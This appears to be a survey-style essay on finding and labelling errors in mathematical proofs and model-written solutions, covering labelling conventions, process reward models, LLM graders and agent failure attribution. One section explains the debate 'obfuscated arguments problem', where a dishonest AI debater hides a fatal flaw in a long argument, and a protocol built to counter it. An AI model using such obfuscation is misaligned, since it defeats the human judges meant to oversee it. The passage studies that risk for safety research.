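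Quantifiers, the words "for every" and "there is", can drift in a similar way:

1. For every integer n there is an integer M larger than n.
2. Choose such an M.
3. Then M is larger than every integer.

If M in step 2 can depend on n, step 2 is correct and step 3 is the first error. If M must be the same for all n, step 2 is wrong and step 3 follows from it. The wording allows either reading. In a research paper, an author may introduce a constant that depends on n and treat it as fixed many pages later.

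Writing everything out formally removes much of this ambiguity. A formal sequence of the kind Hilbert described rules out both the missing case and the loop. But every line in the proof of the converse can be valid, and the proof fails only because its last line is not the theorem. A labeller could add a line such as "this proves the theorem" and mark it as the first error. That label would be consistent but would give the author little help. For omissions and loops, a description of the gap or a list of the steps involved is more useful than a single step number.

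### How mathematicians check papers

Referees do not guarantee that published proofs are correct. Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* draws on interviews with 95 journal editors and more than 100 referee reports. The mathematicians valued peer review because it adds some certainty, though they knew that mistakes get through. Referees can also disagree about whether an argument is a proof, especially about whether a gap is substantial. So even a reader who finds the weak point in a proof may not reach a verdict that others accept.

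Several groups studied one of Voevodsky's papers in seminars from 1993 and used it in their work, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake only in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be salvaged as stated, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky believed the mistake had gone unnoticed because people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they already accept.

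Estimates of how many published papers contain errors are rough. Greiffenhagen repeats an editor's remark, made somewhat in jest, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed, and cites a 1935 book by Maurice Lecat that listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Lamport had said in talks that about a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems, but *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) corrects this to incorrect proofs or theorems. The evidence came from reviews by a single careful reader, George Bergman.

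The difference between the two versions matters because a wrong proof often has a true conclusion. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern Branwen gives his impression that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an example of this pattern in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*. He had earlier admitted four substantive errors in published papers, none of which affected the papers' main messages.

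Such anecdotes may be a biased sample. According to John D. Cook, Doron Zeilberger thinks that most papers are never read or used to prove anything else. A false theorem in such a paper could go unnoticed indefinitely, and so could a bad proof of a true one. Nobody knows what proportion of faulty proofs have true conclusions. If most do, searching for counterexamples to published theorems will miss most of the faulty proofs, because true theorems have no counterexamples.

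### Obfuscated arguments

Someone can also make an error hard to locate on purpose. In AI safety, debate is a proposed method for supervising systems that know more than the people judging them. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge follows the dispute down to a claim small enough to check. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described trials in which human debaters argued over physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument for a wrong answer, with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

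An honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be able to say only that some step must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Spot checks don't help the judge much in telling these cases apart. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, checking 20 steps at random finds it with probability 0.02, so an obfuscated argument will usually pass, as a correct one would.

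A cryptographic example shows how far apart the verdict and the location can be. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests prove that it is not prime without finding either factor. Suppose a dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor equal to or above X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

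The honest debater knows at once that step 1 or step 2 is false. But to say whether the first error is step 1, the debater must know whether the smaller prime factor is below X. Anyone who could answer this for every X could find that factor by binary search in about 1,024 questions, so locating the error is as hard as factoring the number. The example is slightly flawed because a judge might notice that the dishonest argument has a suspicious form, while the physics arguments had no such obvious sign.

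Writing out the entire argument for checking would solve the problem if the argument were short enough. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may do a short computation whose human-readable version is too long to produce. Debate therefore breaks a problem into subproblems and explores only one path through them, which lets a dishonest debater choose a division that hides the flaw.

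Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply with a protocol that does not require the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge. The prover gains only if the estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named.

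Suppose an argument has 20 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can reject the conclusion without locating the false step, by giving each step a probability of 0.95. A prover who contests any of the steps gains nothing on average, because 0.95 is the right probability given what both sides know.

Formally, the estimator has to choose its probabilities so that a test built from the prover's strategy has an average result on the estimator's answers that differs by less than some small δ from its average result on the true answers. The prover's expected gain from a round is then also less than δ, and adding up the rounds limits what a dishonest prover can gain from the whole debate.

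The guarantee that honest debaters can win with about as much computation as their opponents depends on a stability assumption. Small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the answer to the main question. This is plausible for a conclusion with several separate lines of support, but much less so for a long proof in which every step is necessary. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 0.999 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is about 0.37. An honest prover with a correct proof of this form might therefore fail to convince the judge unless it finds a more robust argument for the same theorem.

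## Cascading errors: what to call the steps after the first mistake

Even when everyone agrees where a proof first goes wrong, the later steps still need a label, and people who mark proofs choose different ones. Programmers meet a similar problem when one missing bracket produces a page of compiler messages. Much of the disagreement about proofs comes from treating three questions about a later step as one:

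- Is the step true?
- Does it follow from the steps it uses?
- Does it depend on the error, directly or through other steps?

For the proof about n³ − n, whose first error is step 2, the answers are:

| Step | True for every odd n? | Follows? | Depends on step 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: 16 divides (n − 1)(n + 1) | no | yes | yes |
| 4: 8 divides n³ − n | yes | yes | yes, through step 3 |
| 5: 3 divides one of any three consecutive integers | yes | yes | no |
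| 6: 24 divides n³ − n | yes | yes | yes, through step 4 |

A reader who cares only about truth will object to step 3, one who cares only about inference won't object to any step in the table, and one who cares about dependence will object to steps 3, 4 and 6.

A step that follows from its premises and depends on no error cannot be false, so any false step after the first error is either an inherited error or a new mistake. A new mistake can also produce a true statement. For example, a solution might find x = 2 when the correct value is 3, then state that x² + 1 = 10. The value 10 is correct, but only because the second mistake cancels the first, since 10 doesn't follow from x = 2.

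### Correct reasoning from a false premise

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid inference from a false premise can have a true or a false conclusion. Step 3, which is false, implies the true statement that 8 divides n³ − n. Together with step 5, it implies the false statement that 48 divides n³ − n. Both inferences are valid, but neither gives a reason to believe its conclusion, because both rely on step 3.

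Step 2 can do even more damage because it leads to a contradiction. If 4 divides both n − 1 and n + 1, it also divides their difference, which is 2. Then 2 = 4k for some integer k, so 1 = 2k. Raising both sides to the tenth power gives 1 = 1,024k¹⁰, so 1,024 divides 1 and therefore every integer. Step 2 therefore yields a short "proof" that n³ − n is always divisible by 1,024, which is false for n = 3, where n³ − n = 24.

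In standard logic, any statement Q follows from a statement P and its negation: P implies "P or Q", which together with the negation of P implies Q. So once a proof contains a contradiction, every possible later step would pass if a labeller asked only whether it follows from everything the proof has said so far. The labeller needs to ask whether the step follows from the premises it uses, by the reasoning it gives.

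Some correct proofs contain false lines on purpose. To show that √2 is irrational, a writer assumes that √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b, and derives consequences until two conflict. The false lines are not errors, because the writer claims only that they follow from the assumption, and then rejects that assumption. A critic that marked every false line as an error would reject all such proofs.

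### Labelling conventions and their reasons

Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error because they consider the correctness of later steps debatable. In their example, a solution calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. Later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value, so it is hard to say whether they are correct. Labelling only the first error avoids that dispute, but it leaves out all information about later steps, including any new mistakes.

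*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of model-written solutions to recent olympiad problems, uses a stricter rule. Experts labelled every step and counted it as wrong if it contained a mistake or was derived from one. The paper's reason is that competitions award full points only when the entire solution is correct. The experts marked 780 of 1,860 steps as wrong, but this is not a count of separate mistakes, since one early mistake can make many later steps count as wrong.

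Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish two types of error. A native error is a mistake in the step itself, while an accumulation error is a valid step with at least one wrong premise. They object to the usual practice of discarding everything after the first mistake because it hides the difference between these two types. Accumulation errors include inherited errors, but also steps that are true but rely on a false premise, such as step 4 of the example.

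School examiners often give credit for correct work after a mistake. Exam Papers Practice's *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 TZ1 SL markscheme*, a copy of a markscheme for the International Baccalaureate, calls this credit follow-through marks. A candidate earns them by correctly using a wrong answer from an earlier part of the question. If part (a) asks for the side of a square and a candidate finds 6 instead of 5, an area of 36 in part (b) can still earn full marks, because those marks are for knowing how to find an area.

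Exam boards limit credit for work that follows a mistake. Under the guidance for AQA's *Level 2 Certificate in Further Mathematics* (2024), a student can earn a follow-through mark without having earned all the earlier marks, but must have earned the ones named in the mark scheme. Cambridge International's *FAQs for IGCSE Mathematics 0580 0980* lists the abbreviation "nfww", for "not from wrong working", which lets examiners withhold credit for a right answer reached by a wrong method.

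The most important limit for proofs is in the marking instructions of the Scottish exam board, SQA (2026). The last mark in a "Show that" question is normally not available as follow-through, because the question already states the result and a candidate could write it down without working that supports it. Under the same instructions, examiners must keep checking all the working even after an early, fundamental misunderstanding, because the candidate may still earn marks later.

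The number of wrong steps in the six-line proof depends heavily on the convention:

| Convention | Steps that count as wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Label only the earliest error (Zheng and colleagues) | 2; steps 3 to 6 get no label | 1 |
| Mark false statements | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Give follow-through credit, except for the final result | 2 and 6 | 2 |
| Mark mistakes and whatever derives from them (Pandit and colleagues) | 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 4 |
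| Separate native from accumulation errors (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 2 is native; 3, 4 and 6 are accumulation errors | 1 + 3 |
| Mark everything from the first error onwards | 2 to 6 | 5 |

A process reward equal to the share of correct steps could therefore range from 1/6 to 5/6 for the same proof. Two datasets that report different shares of wrong steps may contain equally good proofs.

### Tracing errors through premises

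To separate native errors from accumulation errors, Mukherjee and colleagues first have a language model list the premises of each step. The model then looks for native errors by checking each step in isolation for mathematical mistakes and checking whether it is logically consistent with its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and labels a step an accumulation error if it passed both checks but has a wrong premise.

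In the proof about n³ − n, if the model flags only step 2, the program labels steps 3, 4 and 6 in turn and leaves step 5 marked correct.

Premise tracing helped models recognise far more accumulation errors in grade-school problems that a model had answered wrongly. Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of these errors when it read all the preceding text and chose a label directly, and 58% with premise tracing. GPT-4o improved from 13% to 45%. Both models also mistook more correct steps for errors, with accuracy on correct steps falling from 97% to 89% for Llama and from 96% to 94% for GPT-4o.

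Part of this gain is built into the method, because the language model no longer has to recognise accumulation errors. It finds the native errors, and the program traces the steps that depend on them. But if the model misses a native error, the program has nothing to trace, and the steps that depend on that error can all pass.

Mistakes in the list of premises can also lead to wrong labels. If the model wrongly listed step 3 as a premise of step 5, the program would label step 5 an accumulation error. Mukherjee and colleagues regard extra premises as harmless and worry mainly about missing ones, since a step may be impossible to verify without them. That is reasonable when checking a step but not when tracing errors. Extra premises were common. On competition problems, about 30% of the premises that GPT-4o listed did not match the reference labels.

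A model checking for mathematical mistakes can also confuse the two types. If it looks at step 3 alone and tries n = 3, it will find that the statement is false and may report a native error. To classify the error correctly, it has to check whether step 3 would be right if step 2 were.

### When language models give follow-through credit

To give follow-through credit, a grader must distinguish work that is correct except for a wrong value from work that the mistake has made worthless. Language models are often too generous. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared model and expert scores on 224 answers from real high-school exams. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert by at least two points on 64 of them. In 26 of those cases, they disagreed about how serious an error was, and the model often gave follow-through credit for reasoning that the student had not supplied. The answers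 were fairly clear-cut to mark, since a second human marker never differed from the first by as much as two points on a sample of 50.

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a similar dispute over how much one mistake in a handwritten answer spoiled the later work. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a wrong substitution as a minor numerical slip and gave the answer 4 out of 5. The human marker gave it 1, on the grounds that the substitution invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it.

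Graders can also be too harsh. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) presents ProofGrader, a grader that sometimes penalized one flaw twice. It withheld several partial marks because of the flaw and also applied a general deduction for a major error, so a solution with substantial progress could score 0 out of 7. Even a mislabelled point could lead it to treat a long series of later steps as unproved. *RefGrader* (2025) tries to make such decisions explicit by requiring the grader to write out how each error affects later steps before it awards points.

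### An early flaw in olympiad proofs

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether graders count an early flaw against later items in a marking scheme. The researchers started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors chosen to lose a certain number of the seven points. Errors in fundamental steps lost more points because they usually affected later items too. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions, and 85% of their grades were within one point of each other before they discussed and settled their differences.

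Language models graded the solutions in two settings. In the full setting they received a reference solution and the marking scheme, and in the blind setting they received only the problem and the solution to be graded. The additional material improved agreement with the experts on average, but three weaker graders did worse with it:

| Grader | Agreement, blind | Agreement, full | Average error in points, blind | Average error in points, full |
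|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.44 | 3.07 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.88 | 2.23 |

Agreement here means quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large differences most. The two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76. For GPT-5 Mini, the ordinary correlation with the expert grades was higher in the full setting (0.52 against 0.46). The marking scheme seems to have helped that model rank the solutions while making its grades less accurate.

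One faulty solution to Problem 6, which is about sharing cupcakes, began by defining the wrong graph and then applied Hall's theorem, a result about when everyone in a group can get a suitable partner. The experts gave it 0. GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 0.75 over 16 blind attempts but 5.62 with the marking scheme. With the scheme, the model gave no credit for the definition but partial credit for the later items, even though it noted that they relied on the definition.

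Kimi-K2.5 also graded a Problem 6 solution that the experts had scored at 0. It gave an average of 0.69 in the blind setting, but 7 out of 7 every time with the scheme. Its failure differed from GPT-5 Mini's because it accepted the faulty definition as "a viable reformulation" and so had identified no flaw to trace through the later steps. GPT-5 Mini would do better here if it traced more carefully which steps depend on the error, but Kimi-K2.5 would first have to find the error.

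Ospanov and colleagues attribute the problem to the marking scheme's format. The grader decides on each item separately, and a small model can match the words "Hall's theorem" in the solution to the same words in the scheme. They report that larger graders, such as GPT-5, do carry errors across items. But Gemini 3 Pro, also a large model, failed in the same way on Problem 6. It penalised the definition but gave full credit for the two items built on it, and its majority grade was 6 for a solution worth 0.

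Voting did not help, because Gemini's 16 attempts agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 solutions. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate the arguments. This method produced the correct 0 on Problem 6 and reduced Gemini's average over-grading from 1.38 points to 0.34.

The cases involving smaller models have the largest gaps between the two settings, so they are not typical. Some of the disagreement may also be about the marking convention rather than the mathematics. Whoever writes the marking scheme decides whether a correct use of Hall's theorem on the wrong graph deserves a point. According to Ospanov and colleagues, the 2026 olympiad schemes specify overarching deductions for such cases. A grader without that instruction could reasonably treat the items as separate, though a total of 6 or 7 is harder to defend for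 a proof that fails at the start.

### Solutions that repair their own mistakes

Language models often write long solutions that include failed attempts, corrections and changes of approach. Suppose the proof about n³ − n had an extra line after step 3: "Wait, n − 1 and n + 1 cannot both be multiples of 4. One is a multiple of 4 and the other is even, so 8 divides their product." Steps 2 and 3 would still be false, but step 4 could use the correction, and steps 4 to 6 would be sound.

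The first error in this text is still step 2. However, the text ends with a complete argument for the theorem, so the rule that any wrong step makes a proof invalid is now misleading. A reader has to set aside the withdrawn steps before judging the proof that remains.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well process reward models, which score single steps, judge solutions in which mistakes are later corrected. They compared these with solutions in which every step was right. All the solutions had correct final answers. The best of three existing models accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. Another accepted 79% and 27%, respectively.

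The standard way of preparing training data partly explains this. It keeps every step of a correct solution but only the steps up to the first error of a faulty one, so the model never sees a recovery. Yang and colleagues label the later steps too, using two rules:

- **Error propagation:** after a mistake, a step is incorrect if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
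- **Error cessation:** after a mistake, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or introduces a new approach that is free of errors.

These rules handle the extra line in the example well, but they don't clearly cover step 5. That step doesn't build on step 2, so it isn't propagation, but it also doesn't correct step 2 or begin a new approach. Premise tracing handles it more easily because only the step's premises matter.

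Yang and colleagues trained a process reward model on 1.7 million samples that a language model produced by applying the rules. On labelled steps, the reward model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best earlier model. When choosing among 64 candidate solutions to each problem in the MATH500 test set, it picked a correct solution for 81.6% of problems, compared with 77.8% for the next-best model.

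Yang and colleagues also trained one version on complete solutions and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. With 64 candidates, the complete version scored 79.2% on MATH500 and the truncated one 78.0%. The truncated version also reached 79.2% when it was trained on enough additional solutions to match the complete version's number of labelled steps. On 30 harder competition problems, the complete version solved seven and the truncated version with extra data solved five, but this difference is too small to show much. The clearest advantage of labelling past the first error is therefore that each solution provides more training data.

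Labelling rules differ on whether a mistake still counts as an error after the solution corrects it. Under the labelling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a step is incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. Step 2 is therefore incorrect under those instructions, but it would not count as an error under the rule in *OPV*, because the solution later corrects it.

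Human graders usually judge a finished proof only by its final argument. ProofGrader instead combined all the attempts in a text, and sometimes gave a score of nearly zero to a solution that abandoned a bad approach and then proved the theorem completely.

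## Steps that are wrong yet harmless, and the step that decides the result

The first error in a proof may not be the one that makes it fail. A proof can contain a harmless slip in its third line and fail many lines later because of a mistake that is hard to repair. Annotators who label only the first error would mark the slip. Some researchers therefore ask experts to separate small errors from serious ones, and others instead label the step that decided the result.

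### Why some errors do no harm

An error can leave the conclusion supported for at least five reasons, each with its own test:

| Why the error does no harm | Test |
|---|---|
| No later step uses it | Delete the step |
| The text repairs it later | Delete the step and everything that still relies on it |
| It is too small to affect the conclusion | Put in the correct value and redo the later steps |
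| Another error cancels it | Correct both errors together |
| A true but weaker claim would do | Replace the step with the weaker claim and recheck the steps that use it |

The error is harmless if what remains after the test still supports the conclusion.

Suppose the proof about n³ − n included the remark that n³ − n is never a multiple of 5. The remark is false, since n = 5 gives 120, but no other step uses it. Yeadon and colleagues found a real example in a model's solution to a problem about a wave passing through a slab whose properties change over time. The model wrongly gave the transmitted wave a fixed wavenumber. This error affects the wave's phase, but the problem required only its amplitude. In another solution, about quantum channels, a model first gave a rank as 1. Several steps later it computed the matrix, got rank d, and reached the correct bound.

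Whether an error is small enough to be harmless depends on the conclusion. To prove that π² < 10, a writer might use π < 3.15 and miscalculate 3.15² as 9.9125. The correct value is 9.9225, which is still below 10. If the claim were π² < 9.92, the same slip would matter, because 9.9225 is above 9.92. The claim would still be true, but proving it would take a sharper bound on π.

When two errors cancel, correcting only one of them can make the answer wrong. One solution in the same collection had to multiply two sums and gave each an incorrect extra factor, the Jacobi symbol (2/n), which is 1 or −1 for odd n. The two factors multiplied to 1, so the answer was right. For n = 3 the symbol is −1, so correcting only one of the sums would have given the wrong sign. Software testers call correct output from a faulty run "coincidental correctness".

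The one-line repair of the proof about n³ − n replaces step 2 with a weaker, true claim that still establishes the divisibility by 8 that step 4 uses. Deleting step 2 would not have worked, because it is the only justification for step 3.

Passing one of these tests shows that an error is harmless, but failing one shows only that one repair doesn't work. To call an error fatal, a reader has to judge that no other small repair exists. A reader can overlook a small repair, or expect one where none exists. The mistake that Suslin found in Bloch's lemma affected a single paragraph, but the replacement took thirty pages.

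### False steps and true steps without a reason

Suppose a writer replaced steps 2 and 3 with the statement that 8 divides (n − 1)(n + 1), which is true, but gave no reason for it. Whether the omission is an error depends on the reader, since a number theorist would see the reason at once and a beginner might not. The tests above don't fit this case well, because deleting or weakening the step would not supply the missing reason.

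Yeadon and colleagues count a step as an error only if it asserts something false. They accept omitted derivations and plausible but unsupported claims. In *AdvancedMathBench*, experts accept a claim only if the proof justifies it sufficiently. They class small missing justifications as minor errors, and unjustified inferences as serious errors when the argument depends on them.

The stricter rule matters for a model-written proof in the benchmark. The task was to prove that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof showed that a shortest curve must have constant curvature, so it must be a circle, and concluded in step 9 that the circle is the shortest. The conclusion is true, but the proof never showed that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive integer, because any n > 1 is smaller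 than n² and so cannot be the largest, which leaves only 1.

A critic looking only for false statements might accept step 9, because its claim about circles is true. That risk is tolerable for physics questions with a checkable answer. But the writer of a proof knows the conclusion in advance, and the proof's only fault can be a missing reason.

### Recoverable and fatal errors

The proof about the circle also had a sign mismatch in step 5, where it defined a normal vector pointing to the right of the curve but used a formula for one pointing to the left. A label for only the first error would have marked this mismatch and left out the gap in step 9.

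This is the reason *AdvancedMathBench* gives for rejecting labels of the first error only. Model-written proofs often contain minor slips before a more substantial failure, so annotators who stop at the first error may record something trivial and never reach the flaw that invalidates the argument. The benchmark uses two categories instead:

- A fatal error is a serious flaw that breaks the overall chain of reasoning or prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion. Examples are proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient.
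- A recoverable error is a local problem that a minor correction or extra justification can fix without changing the main strategy. Examples are notation slips, small algebraic mistakes and wrong sign conventions.

For each of 888 proofs, experts recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and a comment explaining what was wrong. They did not have to list errors after the first fatal one, because the argument had already failed. For the proof about the circle, they marked step 5 as recoverable and step 9 as fatal. When they could not decide whether an error was recoverable or fatal, they flagged it for discussion.

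Under these definitions, step 2 of the proof about n³ − n is most naturally a recoverable error, because the plan of proving divisibility by 8 and by 3 still works. According to the annotation guide, recoverable errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof. But the benchmark's scoring counts a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so a critic would have to reject this one to be scored as right. The scheme therefore changes which error the label emphasises but does not make the verdict more lenient.

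### Twenty-four right answers with wrong steps

How often an error is harmless is hard to estimate, because most datasets record where an error is but not what it did. Yeadon and colleagues provide a small count. Three language models wrote 237 solutions to 79 physics questions. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite at least one false step. The researchers sorted the 24 by the role of the error:

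| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| In a supplementary claim that the answer did not need | 7 |
| Numerical or algebraic, with no effect on the requested result | 7 |
| In the argument that was supposed to support the answer | 2 |

In one of the last two cases, the question was about how fitting a mute to a violin's bridge changes the parameters of a model of the instrument. One part was whether the last parameter in the group (μ, a₂, f₂) goes up or down. That parameter is f₂, a resonance frequency, but the language model argued that the amplitude a₂ decreases and answered "down". The answer was still right, because the mute's added mass also lowers f₂.

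The other question was how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14 in a theory with extra dimensions. The model's solution used a symmetry argument to conclude that the nonzero eigenvalues come in exactly equal pairs, then estimated them using a wrong frequency. The two relevant eigenvalues actually differ slightly, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. However, the false symmetry argument was the reason given for expecting a pair at all. Showing without it that two nonzero eigenvalues lie below 14 would require a new calculation, which is more than a small repair.

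The errors in the other 22 solutions did not affect the answer. That proportion is high partly because the group excludes solutions whose errors changed the answer, which are counted among the 83. Of all 107 solutions with an error, about one in five had a right answer and only harmless errors of these kinds. The count may also depend on the annotation rules, because annotators in a pilot study disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. In a proof of a given theorem, the proportion could be quite different, because a writer who already knows the conclusion can reach it even with a bad argument.

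### The decisive error

In one example from the instructions for these annotations, the first error does not cause the wrong answer. The problem says that a body falls from height R. Step 2 of the solution uses 2R, and step 7 separately uses a wrong displacement, which determines the numerical answer. Annotators had to mark step 2. Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule because deciding which error caused the result is an additional, less reliable judgment.

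People who debug AI agents usually want the cause. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and some systems divide a task among several agents. When such a system fails, its developer needs to know which agent to change and what it did wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the target by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Then:

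- Step t is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.
- If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

Which error is decisive depends on how the later steps change after a correction. The definition says that they change so as to ensure correctness. If we take this literally, a perfect solver takes over after the correction, so correcting any mistake leads to success as long as the task is still solvable. The decisive error is then usually the first error, even if it was harmless. If instead only the steps that depend on the correction change, correcting 2R to R in the falling-body problem leaves the wrong displacement in place, and step 7 is decisive. But under this narrower reading, a run with two independent fatal errors has no decisive error, because correcting only one of them doesn't fix the result.

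The team collected 184 failures from 127 systems for the Who&When dataset. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, partly because several agents had often made mistakes and the experts had to choose the most serious one. The best automated result was 53.5% accuracy for identifying the responsible agent, but only 14.2% for identifying the step. Showing a model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time generally worked best for finding the step. On the shorter logs, a model shown the whole log found the right step less often than random guessing would have.

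These results came from GPT-4o, and newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on part of the same dataset. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved the procedure by having a model draw a graph of which steps use which earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent missed an entry in it at step 16, and step 19 gave a count of five instead of six. The graph linked the three steps, and the method correctly chose step 16.

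| Method and data | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-4o methods, Who&When (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Opus 5, long logs from a hand-built system (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Opus 5, short logs from generated systems (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 with a dependency graph, Who&When (Deng and colleagues) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
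| GLM-5.2 with a dependency graph, injected errors (Deng and colleagues) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Finding the agent is easier partly because there are fewer agents than steps, and a critic can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. The results for Opus 5 on long logs are imprecise, since the percentages imply a test set of only 28 failures. The last row uses text runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, in which each run contains one inserted error. The same language model found 69.7% of these inserted errors just by reading the whole log, compared with 17.9% of the natural errors in Who&When. An inserted error has a known position and no competing mistakes before it, so the higher scores are weak evidence of how well critics handle messy failures.

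Calling an error decisive is a claim about what would have happened if it had been corrected, but most critics only read the log and guess. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should correct the suspected error and rerun the agent, or validate their method against cases where someone has done so. Such reruns are hard to do correctly. In one test, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each one. At the higher failure rate, 20 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original because the saved state omitted the position in the stream of random numbers. When they saved that position too, all 24 matched.

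*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a way to run such a test, which is to replace one step and check whether the run now succeeds. Among the successful replacements, it prefers the one closest to the original text, much like searching for a small repair to a proof. However, *CausalFlow* measures closeness by comparing words position by position, so adding one word at the start of a step can make a tiny change look large.

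A written proof has no hidden state, because a new writer needs only the text so far to continue it. This makes it easy to test a proof or solution by finishing it many times.

### Labels from finished solutions

A rollout is an attempt to finish a solution from a given step. The binary search of Luo and colleagues relies on hard labels, which mark a step as correct if at least one rollout from it succeeds, so the first wrong step is the first one from which no rollout succeeds. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed.

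Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, object that rollouts estimate whether a particular model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. Some researchers want that estimate. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the term "process reward model" sometimes refers to a model that predicts eventual success instead of judging steps.

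Suppose each rollout from a step succeeds with probability 0.1. With eight rollouts, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. This holds for both a false step that the model repairs one time in ten and a correct step that leaves work so hard that the model finishes it one time in ten. The method therefore marks the correct step as wrong 43% of the time. With 64 rollouts, at least one succeeds with probability 0.999, so the method almost always accepts the correct step, but it accepts the false step just as often.

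Rollouts don't reliably find the decisive error either. Suppose step 2 of a solution contains a wrong value, which the model would correct in half of its rollouts. This solution carries the value forward until, after step 7, no rollout succeeds. Step 2 is decisive, because correcting it would have led to the right answer. But checking with rollouts flags step 7, because that is the first step after which they all fail.

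Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared rollouts with other sources of labels by training a process reward model on each and testing it on ProcessBench. The labels from rollouts and from a language model judge covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels covered a different set of 264,000. The table gives the share of faulty solutions in which the trained model found the exact first error, and the share of error-free solutions that it accepted. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares, averaged over four sets of problems.

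| Source of labels | Grade-school: located / passed | Omni-MATH: located / passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts per step | 62.3% / 91.2% | 12.1% / 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 44.0% / 99.0% | 22.3% / 95.4% | 46.5 |
| People | 53.1% / 95.3% | 29.8% / 86.3% | 56.5 |

Rollouts work well for grade-school problems, which the model can nearly always finish from a correct start. On olympiad-level problems, the model trained on rollouts missed most errors and rejected almost half of the error-free solutions. This would be expected if its labels had marked harmless errors as correct and difficult but correct steps as wrong.

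Solutions with a right answer and a wrong step show more directly how models tolerate harmless errors. The researchers trained one version of a base model on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of rollout labels, and another version of the same model on human labels. On average, the first identified the error in 3.8% of these solutions and the second in 38.2%.

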